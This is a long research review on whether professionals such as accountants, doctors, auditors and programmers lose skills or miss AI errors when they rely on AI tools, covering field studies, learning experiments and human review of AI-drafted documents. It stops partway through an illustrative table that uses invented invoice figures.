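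By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues saw the accountants' skills clearly improving. One accountant said the whole process had become clearer and she no longer had to check the instructions all the time. Another was less happy, because she had mainly done basic accounting before and now spent most of her time on fixed assets. Their manager was deeply frustrated by the loss of the program but thought the return to manual work might have been good for the team, because people who understand the calculations can tell when a number makes no sense. The firm later tried to automate some repetitive steps again, while asking the team to keep the know-how.

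The recovery suggests that people can rebuild this kind of skill if they have time, old files to learn from and somebody to ask. A firm that stopped using an AI document system might find this harder. The accountants could partly reconstruct the old program's fixed rules in a spreadsheet, but nobody could do the same for the way a language model picks out contract clauses that look risky.

### How much one firm can show

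The case shows how a skill can disappear unnoticed, but not how often this happens or how much skill people lose. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after their use of the program. The evidence is mostly what people remembered, and memories of this kind are imprecise. The two papers even give different lengths of time for the firm's use of the program, over a decade in the 2018 paper and seven years in the 2023 paper.

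The number of people who experienced the erosion first-hand is also very small. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report only four among the employees they interviewed, and at least one of those hadn't lost the skill in the strict sense. According to the 2018 paper, she had never done fixed-asset accounting by hand before the program came, so she had never learned the skill. The colleague with 15 years at the firm is a much clearer example of erosion, since she had done the work before and later felt unsure how to do it.

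Some of the trouble would have occurred even if everyone's memory had been perfect. The tax rules changed nearly every year, so an accountant who remembered how to do the job in 2007 would have had to catch up. Some of the complaints were about the large amount of extra manual work that the new system created. The unrecorded differences are the strongest evidence of a real gap in knowledge, because some of the accountants didn't know that this step existed.

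The researchers showed the model to four people at two other accounting companies to see whether it made sense there. All four regarded skill erosion as a real concern and found the model useful. This makes it less likely that the firm was an isolated case, but four people's agreement with a diagram is little evidence of how common the problem is.

The Finnish case may be a better guide to what happens once AI systems become very reliable than to what is happening now. The accountants stopped checking because the program was almost never wrong. Current AI agents are wrong much more often, as Huang and colleagues found with audit work papers. A reviewer who keeps finding mistakes gets some practice and has a reason to stay alert. However, the tax office eventually complained in the Finnish case, while an auditor who misses a risky clause in a contract may never hear about it.

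In an earlier study, *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, Axelsen (2012) tested the prediction, from the theory of technology dominance, that long use of decision aids erodes skill. Axelsen interviewed 19 senior auditors in three offices and analysed the transcripts with text-analysis software. Auditors who had used an aid for longer, depended on it more, or left more of the routine work to it seemed to know less, both about facts and rules and about how to carry out procedures. This fits the Finnish case. But Axelsen inferred knowledge from the way auditors talked, and people who describe a procedure poorly may still be able to do it. The auditors who relied most on the aid may also have known less to begin with.

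### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The task resembles document review because an expert searches a lot of normal material for a few abnormal things. Colonoscopy also has a standard score, the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

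*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

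The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the clinics also got busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that doctors might have found less simply because they were busier and more tired. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this explanation.

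*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published objections and gives particular weight to the study's other measures. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could have been chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. If the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas, both measures should arguably have shown a clear decline, although advanced adenomas are rare enough that a modest one would be hard to see.

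Two other results in the paper are also reasons for caution. The clinic with the highest initial detection rate, nearly 40%, had the largest fall, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to drop back by themselves. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. This difference could be chance. If it is real, the doctors' skill may have fallen by more than the AI could make up for, but the simpler explanation is that something about the patients or the workload lowered detection rates both with and without the AI after it was introduced.

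Even if the AI did cause the fall, a change of habit seems a more likely explanation than lost skill, because three months is a very short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may put more effort into other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They regard this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the AI is missing or wrong. Three of the study's authors, replying to these and other critics, described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

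### The follow-up studies

A larger Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure this time was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of the six finished with a higher rate than they started with, and the other three with a lower one.

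The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the Norwegian result for experienced doctors has a fairly wide margin of error. It is consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A loss nearly as large as the Polish one is therefore possible, though not the most likely reading.

The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and may have gone back to their old way of looking by then, which is why Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it properly. Doctors who never relied on the AI would have no reason to get worse without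 it. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, had relied completely on their tool.

In a third, much longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years, over 4,712 colonoscopies. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the examinations they did without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial in the journal that published the study, describes this as reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The doctors could also have improved through three years of experience, and might have improved more without the AI, so their improvement doesn't rule out some loss of skill.

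Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill is unlikely in this kind of work, but a temporary drop in attention is still plausible. Employers should care about that too, because an unexpected AI failure is much more like a day without AI at the Polish clinics than like the final phase of the Norwegian trial, when doctors knew for months that they were working without it.

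### What pilots keep and what they lose

Spotting a growth on a screen mostly takes perception and attention, while much of document review is reasoning. Research on airline pilots suggests that reasoning suffers more when people stop practising. Casner and colleagues (2014) studied pilots who fly highly automated aircraft. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, automation left the pilots' manual control largely intact but weakened the thinking needed to keep track of the situation, work out what had failed and decide what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

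Some evidence on manual control is less reassuring. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the colonoscopy researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that heavy automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. How well pilots keep these skills may depend on how often they still fly by hand, which is partly why regulators have rules about practice.

The finding about thinking is more relevant to auditors and compliance staff, since their work involves almost no manual skill. An auditor who has read only summaries of leases for years can still fill in a work paper, but may be slower to work out why two figures disagree. Similarly, the Finnish accountants could still enter the assets and run a spreadsheet, but they no longer knew which differences they needed to record or why.

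The comparison with pilots is limited because accountants rarely have to act within minutes, so they usually have time to look up a rule. But they will only look for a rule if they suspect there is one, and for months nobody at the Finnish firm did.

### The test that document work still needs

Margondai and colleagues list the field evidence that people become less capable without their AI: one contested colonoscopy study, the pattern from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. They list no study from 2025 or 2026 in which auditors, compliance analysts, document reviewers or medical coders worked without their tool after years of using it. Medical coders, who translate patients' records into billing codes, would be especially good subjects because their codes for each record can be compared with an agreed set.

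Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested that researchers compare firms that had kept a software product with similar firms that had dropped it. Five years later, they suggested surveying the same workers repeatedly. Both methods would improve on a single case study, but firms that drop a product may differ in other ways from those that keep it, and surveys can miss a loss that workers have not noticed. The Finnish accountants would have reported no problem at any time before 2015.

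A direct test would be more convincing, and a large audit firm or bank could run one during an ordinary roll-out. Before the AI system arrives, experienced reviewers would check a set of real documents by hand. Researchers would have planted errors in the documents so they could measure each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The firm would then choose at random which teams get the system first and which wait a year or two. Every six months, both groups would check a new set of equally difficult documents without the system. If the teams with the AI got worse and the others didn't, a rule change or a busy season could not easily explain the difference.

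Three additions would make the results more useful. Reviewers whose scores had fallen could practice manually for a week and then take another test, because a quick recovery would suggest a lapsed habit and a slow one would suggest lost knowledge. The test should include errors that only someone who understands the rules could find, such as a missing approval that current policy requires, since the research on pilots suggests that this ability declines first. It should also include hard cases that the AI system doesn't handle, because supporters of upgrading expect staff to use the time they save to get better at those.

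The study would have to be fairly large. Even with 1,443 examinations, the Polish researchers couldn't tell whether detection had fallen by two percentage points or by ten, so a test of a dozen auditors would settle very little. The study would also have to start soon, because once every team in a firm has used the system for a few years, nobody can measure how good the staff were before, and there may be no team still doing the work by hand to compare them with.

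## Do beginners learn less when the tool does the work?

Beginners tend to learn less when a tool gives them finished answers, but AI doesn't always have this effect. In an experiment published in January 2026, programmers who used an AI assistant to learn a new tool understood it less well than those without one. In another, published that July, students who could use the same AI model learned more than those who couldn't, and they still knew more a week later. The evidence from accounting is mostly older and involves simpler software.

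### Accountants who learned with earlier software

McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008), in *Use of knowledge management systems and the impact on the acquisition of explicit knowledge*, compared two ways of training management accountants. One group used a computer system that made reference material easy to find, and the other searched printed material. According to Sutton and colleagues, the group with the system did better on projects during the training. Several weeks later, both groups took a test without reference material, and the group that had used the system remembered less and performed worse. The system had mainly saved these trainees from searching, so some of the learning may have come from the search itself. Accountants can nearly always look things up at work, though, so the test was harder than the job in that respect.

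Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three large international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without their firm's audit software. The firms' software differed in how much it guided auditors' decisions, and auditors who normally worked with little guidance listed more of the relevant risks. The auditors averaged about six years' experience, so many had probably trained on the software. Listing risks without a prompt is close to what a reviewer has to do when an AI system fails to flag something.

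But the auditors had not been assigned to their firms at random. A firm that chooses strict software may also hire different people or train them differently, and a comparison of three firms can't rule this out. Arnold and colleagues describe a similar 2012 study of two firms by Stuart and Prawitt. Auditors from both firms did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the firm with more formal procedures did significantly worse on two complex ones. If that firm had just hired weaker people, they would probably have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were too easy to reveal a difference.

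Interviews suggest that juniors don't always notice what they are missing. At a large firm that Dowling and Leech studied in 2014, new auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because the software made the tasks so easy. More experienced colleagues doubted the new auditors could manage without it. In a 2020 study by Stensjö, however, junior auditors admitted they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. Senior people in most professions complain about juniors, so the senior auditors' doubts are weak evidence. The juniors' admission is more convincing because they had no obvious reason to make themselves look bad.

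### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 freelance and professional programmers. All knew the programming language Python, and more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. They were beginners only at the task, because none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

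Half of the programmers got an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write complete, correct solutions. Both groups could read the instructions and search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find faults in code, work out what code does, and understand the ideas behind the library. They didn't have to write code, because people can easily correct small syntax errors with AI or a web search. The quiz therefore mostly tested the knowledge needed to review code written by AI.

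The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although it is closer to 15% of the 27 points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.738, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the average person without AI would score higher than roughly three-quarters of those with it. A difference this large would be unlikely if AI had no effect (p = 0.010).

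In return, the AI group finished only a little sooner on average, and this could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent a lot of time on their questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total. The AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on the questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Their screen recordings suggest an explanation. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and to fix them, people had to learn some of the ideas that the quiz later tested.

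Programmers in the AI group also rated their learning lower. Some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had paid more attention to the details. The programmers seem to have been more aware of what they had missed than the new auditors in the 2014 study, perhaps because they had just taken a hard quiz. Most auditors never take a test of what they can do without their software.

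### Six ways of using the same assistant

Results varied widely among the people who had AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted these users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
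| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People in the first three groups averaged about 69%, and people in the last three about 33%. Judging from the overall gap, the programmers without AI averaged roughly two-thirds. Half of the AI users therefore appear to have learned about as much as the programmers without AI, and the other half account for the whole deficit.

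The programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that a trainee only has to ask the right questions. The ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. People who were already struggling may have been the most likely to ask the AI for repeated fixes, which would explain why that group was both the slowest and the lowest-scoring. Some people without AI must also have done badly, and that group's average would also rise if its least engaged members were left out. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people.

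*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments in this area have randomly assigned people to different tools or types of feedback, but not to different ways of thinking while they use them. A better tool plausibly works by making people think more, but the experiments don't show this directly.

In the recordings, some people pasted in the AI's code and others typed it out by hand, which took longer. Their quiz scores were about the same. If this is also true of document work, a firm won't teach its trainees much by making them retype figures that the software has already extracted.

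### What carries over from code to documents

Shen and Tamkin's experiment resembles audit work in that beginners have to produce something and will later have to judge similar work by other people or machines. An associate who asks an agent for a finished revenue work paper and files it is doing much the same as the programmers who pasted in code. One who drafts the paper and asks the agent why a bank statement is better evidence than the client's own report is closer to the programmers who asked only about concepts.

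The largest difference between the programmers and audit associates is how they find out that they are wrong. Faulty code often stops running and displays an error message within seconds. A work paper that relies on the wrong document looks fine until somebody reads it carefully. In an audit firm, the closest equivalent to an error message is the senior's review note, which may arrive days later. Associates might therefore lose less than the programmers did if seniors keep sending papers back to them with questions, but they might lose more if the questions go straight to the agent, because they would then miss both the mistake and the correction.

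Experience also matters more in auditing. The programmers had to learn seven core ideas in about half an hour, while an auditor has to learn what ordinary transactions look like in a particular kind of business, which can take years. A one-hour experiment can't show whether AI slows that kind of learning, or whether people who fall behind in the first week catch up by the end of the first year.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and the programmers had to write to it in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm to learning, since the user doesn't have to think about what to ask. The audit agents that Huang and colleagues tested seem to be of this kind, because they drafted a whole work paper in minutes. A reviewer would still come across plenty of errors in that work, but the agent would have made them. Shen and Tamkin didn't test whether people learn as much from finding someone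 else's mistake as from making and fixing their own. Newer systems may also teach better, since several companies offer learning modes meant to explain more or to make the user do some of the work.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI improved learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the students could use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, or any other AI tool. The rest could use only websites, the library and an introductory text. Everyone then took a short test without help, and 204 came back about a week later for another test and another essay, again without AI.

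Students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right on the first test, and those who were allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the gap was 5.1 points. Both differences are 0.27 standard deviations and are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The AI group's second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, although the improvement in overall quality could have been due to chance. About a third of the students who were allowed AI didn't use it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

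Some of the first result may be due to cheating, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the gain. The students who most needed help also seem to have gained the least. Improvement was close to zero for those in the lowest quarter by grades or admission test scores.

The AI group spent no less time on the task overall, but spent 12% less of it writing and 10% more reading and searching. This may be the main reason the two experiments disagree. The programmers were trying to finish quickly for a flat fee, while the students had a fixed period in which to learn and could win money for correct answers. Reading an explanation may also be enough to answer questions about carbon capture, while finding a fault in code takes practice. An associate working to a client's deadline is more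 like the programmers.

The way students used the AI mattered here too. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify the chat logs. About half of the users mainly had the AI help them understand things, and about a third had it do the work. In the first session, the students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays than students without AI. A week later, without AI, that advantage was gone. The students who had asked for help understanding things still did better on the test, by 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.061). Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the programmers' six groups. Even the students who had the AI do the work didn't end up behind those without it, so this result is more favourable than Shen and Tamkin's.

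Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI raised students' scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.18 standard deviations. The average excludes working professionals, and individual results range from clear losses to clear gains. Two other studies also found benefits, one for writing cover letters a day later and one for modifying code a week later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI helped customer-support agents learn on the job. Supporters of the upgrading view therefore have evidence that AI can speed up learning.

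Other studies have found that using AI can impair learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's results in maths and reading while they had it, but afterwards they were less persistent and did worse without it. Strömberg and colleagues found that AI raised students' homework marks but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks, which suggests that they had let the AI do it.

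### Which tools and habits preserved learning

The best test of the design view comes from Turkish high schools, where Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 maths students to one of two AI tutors or to no AI. The first tutor was plain GPT-4. Students who used it did 48% better than the no-AI group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. The second tutor used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Its students did 127% better on the practice problems and about as well as the no-AI group on the exam. The tutor's design therefore appears to have prevented most or all of the harm, but it didn't measurably improve what students could do alone.

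Similarly, an audit tool could alert an associate that one row of a work paper does not match the evidence and leave the associate to find out which figure is wrong.

The evidence that better explanations help is weaker. Arnold and colleagues trained 67 young insolvency specialists, who deal with failing companies, for three days on cases based on real ones. Each trainee used one of four versions of a decision system for most of the cases. Some versions grouped 25 pieces of information on the screen the way experts do, and others listed them alphabetically. Some displayed explanations automatically, starting with definitions and then covering strategy, while others left trainees to open them.

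Before and after the course, trainees arranged the same 25 items by how closely related the items seemed to them. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 on how well it matched that of 14 experts. A score above 0.3 counts as strong agreement.

| Version of the system | Score after training | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list, explanations on request | 0.197 | −0.015 |
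| Alphabetical list, automatic explanations | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert layout, explanations on request | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert layout, automatic explanations | 0.274 | +0.036 |

After three days of cases, trainees with the plainest version were no closer to the experts than when they started. The expert layout seems to have helped, but the test asked trainees to arrange the same items they had seen in the experts' arrangement on their screens, so they may have remembered it without understanding insolvency any better. Memory of the layout can't explain the effect of automatic explanations, but that effect was small enough to be chance. No group trained entirely without the system, and the groups weren't random because firms picked whichever session suited their staff.

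Requiring people to work alone before they can use AI may not help them learn. In a Berlin trial that Contractor and Reyes include in their comparison, students with open access to an AI tutor gained 0.34 standard deviations. Students who could use it only after ten minutes of reading gained 0.13, which could have been chance. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar rule for reviewers, who would record their own view before seeing the agent's. Given the Berlin result, somebody should test that proposal before firms build it into their software. The result doesn't refute the proposal, because reading a text is different from committing to a judgement.

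Among both the programmers and the Middlebury students, people who asked the AI to explain things generally did better later than people who asked it for a finished product. Asking for explanations would be sensible advice for a trainee, but neither experiment randomly assigned people to do it. A firm also can't count on trainees following that advice under pressure. Contractor and Reyes warn that their results apply to a fixed amount of study time and that many students use AI to save time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which covers millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. That study isn't an experiment, but it suggests what may happen when people are free to finish early.

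Research is starting to move closer to professional document work. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 131 students to prepare for bar-exam questions with an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor or a structured scenario in which they applied the law to a set of facts. All three groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether any of these methods is better than studying without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews other recent experiments and finds that none can replace a delayed test of whether people can verify something themselves. A trainee may remember what a break clause is but still miss one on page 40 of a lease.

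Until such tests exist, employers may judge trainees by the work they produce with AI, which can be badly misleading. The Turkish students with plain GPT-4 looked better than their classmates until the exam, as McCall and colleagues' trainees did until the reference material was gone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had chosen to use AI then solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked for help. An audit manager who sees only AI-assisted work papers could easily promote an associate who can't yet check such papers.

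## Do human reviewers catch the errors AI systems make in documents?

Human reviewers catch some errors but miss many they would know how to correct. Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients fixed only about a quarter to a third of the mistakes researchers had planted. Reviewers seem to do better when mistakes are common, or when an AI system points them to evidence and leaves the decision to them. A firm's staff could therefore keep their checking skills and still review documents poorly.

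### Why skilled reviewers miss errors

Automation bias often begins when people see an AI system's answer before forming their own. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this makes them more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose the software reads an invoice and records the €1,860 deposit as the total. A reviewer who knows how to read an invoice will still approve the entry if they just look for 1,860 on the page, but will see the error if they first work out what the company owes.

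Experienced programmers take a similar shortcut when they assume an AI agent's code is right because it passed the automated tests. Auditors do the same when they treat a successful three-way match as proof that an invoice is in order.

When errors are rare, people have little reason to look closely, as at the Finnish accounting firm. If one document in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and finishes early. Skipping the check can even save time overall. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft takes nine lookups of three minutes each, and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so on average it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). If a missed error wasted a hundred hours, as a serious one in an audit easily might, a full check would save time at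 any error rate above 0.45%. However, the person who loses those hours is usually not the reviewer who would do the checking.

Checking part of a draft finds only some of the errors. An AI reviewer in the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 32% of planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers might choose their lookups better or worse than the model did.

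AI errors also lack many of the signs of a weak human draft, such as gaps or awkward sentences. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* points out that an invented audit memo can look exactly like a real one. It also reports that the acting chair of the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, warned in December 2025 that relying too much on AI threatens auditors' scepticism.

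Wrong numbers are especially hard to notice because they look like any other numbers. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for researchers who extract data from published studies, warns that one wrong or missing figure can distort the combined result without anyone noticing. It recommends that AI tools give a quotation or page reference for every value, but these help only if reviewers check them against the source.

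Proper checking also uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that software drafted a note in about a minute and clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave doctors with more editing. An audit manager who has allowed ten minutes for a work paper may be reluctant to accept that checking it takes two hours.

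### Experiments on people who use or check AI output

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026), one of the more encouraging recent studies, tested a tool for reviewing court papers in cases where the person being sued never responded. Before a court rules for the creditor, someone has to confirm that the case meets requirements such as that the debtor agreed to the debt and that the company suing owns it. People who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. More of their positive findings were right, and there was no sign that they missed more.

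So people with AI can review documents better than people without it. But the experiment doesn't show how often they caught the tool's mistakes. If the tool is good enough, their average performance will rise even if they accept all its suggestions.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested deference more directly, using a mistake that took almost no skill to find. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were right. The student deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told others that an AI system had.

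When the initial mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the initial one, and 1.6 points if they believed an AI system had. The raw difference is about 14%, and Goulas and colleagues report 22% after adjusting for teachers' location, experience and other characteristics. When the initial mark was too high, believing it came from an AI system made no measurable difference.

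Teachers also deferred to a human colleague's mark, so most of the shortfall had nothing to do with AI. They also had little at stake, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Still, they deferred more to a strict AI system, and if auditors react the same way, they might see a tool that wrongly flags sound contracts as thorough and trust it. This extra deference appeared among teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, but not clearly among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but firms shouldn't assume that their most digitally confident recruits will be the best at checking AI.

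In a study closer to ordinary document review, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors didn't adequately address the errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

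The doctors caught only 25% to 35% of the errors, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. With a better AI system, errors would be rarer and doctors might look less closely. But the study was small, and doctors in a simulation know that no patient will be harmed.

An omission might be harder to find than a false statement, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A summary of a software contract can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the refund clause. *For the record* makes this point about clinical notes. By contrast, *FlowExtract* (2026), which is about maintenance documents, recommends that software extract only what it is fairly sure of and that people supply what is missing, because they often accept wrong entries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but an experiment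 with four faulty drafts can't settle the question.

AI reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of asking a language model to judge clinical notes against a transcript. Given a correct note and a copy with something added or altered, the model scored the faulty copy lower in 79% to 94% of cases. When the copy had something missing, that fell to between 50% and 63%, and guessing would achieve 50%. The model had no extra time to reason, which might have helped. For now, a firm that adds a second AI system as a checker may still need a person to notice omissions such as a missing refund clause.

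Human review can also be very effective. *For the record* reports that it reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common enough to make the need for checking obvious, and a doctor who has just seen the patient usually knows what the note should say. Someone checking data extracted from a stranger's invoice has neither advantage.

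### Auditors who reject sound advice

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct AI advice. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, attribute this to a threat to auditors' professional identity. They gave highly experienced auditors a case in which a client had valued something using an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today. A valuation specialist told every auditor that the rate was aggressive. The cases differed only in whether the specialist had relied heavily or lightly on AI.

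Before the case, the auditors ranked their own professional skills. Most put analytical thinking near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their weakest skill and others about their strongest. The auditors who wrote about their weakest skill gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent. Those who wrote about their strongest skill didn't react this way.

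Moone's *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (2026) adds that the auditors came from several major firms in the Netherlands and did the task in person, on paper. In the second experiment, auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group who had written about their commute.

Peecher and colleagues conclude that experienced auditors may feel their expertise is becoming obsolete when their firm keeps praising digital skills. Dismissing AI-based advice protects their self-respect. It also left them closer to the client's aggressive figure, and so less sceptical of the client. Distrust of AI is therefore a poor substitute for professional scepticism, because an auditor who ignores an AI system's warning about the client's figure is trusting the client.

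The suggested remedy is a short exercise in which auditors reflect on their strengths. But the specialist's advice was sound in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show whether the exercise would also make auditors more willing to accept bad AI advice. Firms should test for this before adopting the exercise.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* found a similar aversion at a time when very few auditors had used AI at work. In this older experiment, 170 senior associates at the four largest firms reviewed a bank's reserve for bad loans. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some associates read that this evidence came from human specialists, and others read that it came from an AI system.

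When the bank had used a structured method based on market data, associates with AI evidence proposed an average correction of $11.2 million, compared with $19.8 million for those with human evidence. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. The result is fragile, because the main effect is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes the 29 people it left out, who had misremembered key details of the case.

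Auditors treated human specialists inconsistently too. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) describes research in which auditors accepted specialists' estimates without properly testing the data behind them, and other research in which auditors ignored the specialists' work.

### How weak reviewers make a system look better

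Firms may not see poor review in their own statistics, because those statistics often depend on what the reviewers find. The following example uses invented figures.

A system processes 10,000 invoices, and 300 of them contain an error. It sends 1,000 invoices to the exception queue, including 200 of the faulty ones. The other 9,000 pass without review and include the remaining 100 faulty invoices. To measure how well the system works, the firm has its reviewers check a random 5% of the passed invoices. This sample of 450 will contain five faulty invoices on average.

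| | Reviewers who catch 90% of errors | Reviewers who catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in the queue | 180 | 120 |
| Errors missed in the queue | 20 | 80 |
| Errors left in the books, including the 100 that passed | 120 | 180 |
| Errors found in the sample, on average | 4.5 | 3 |
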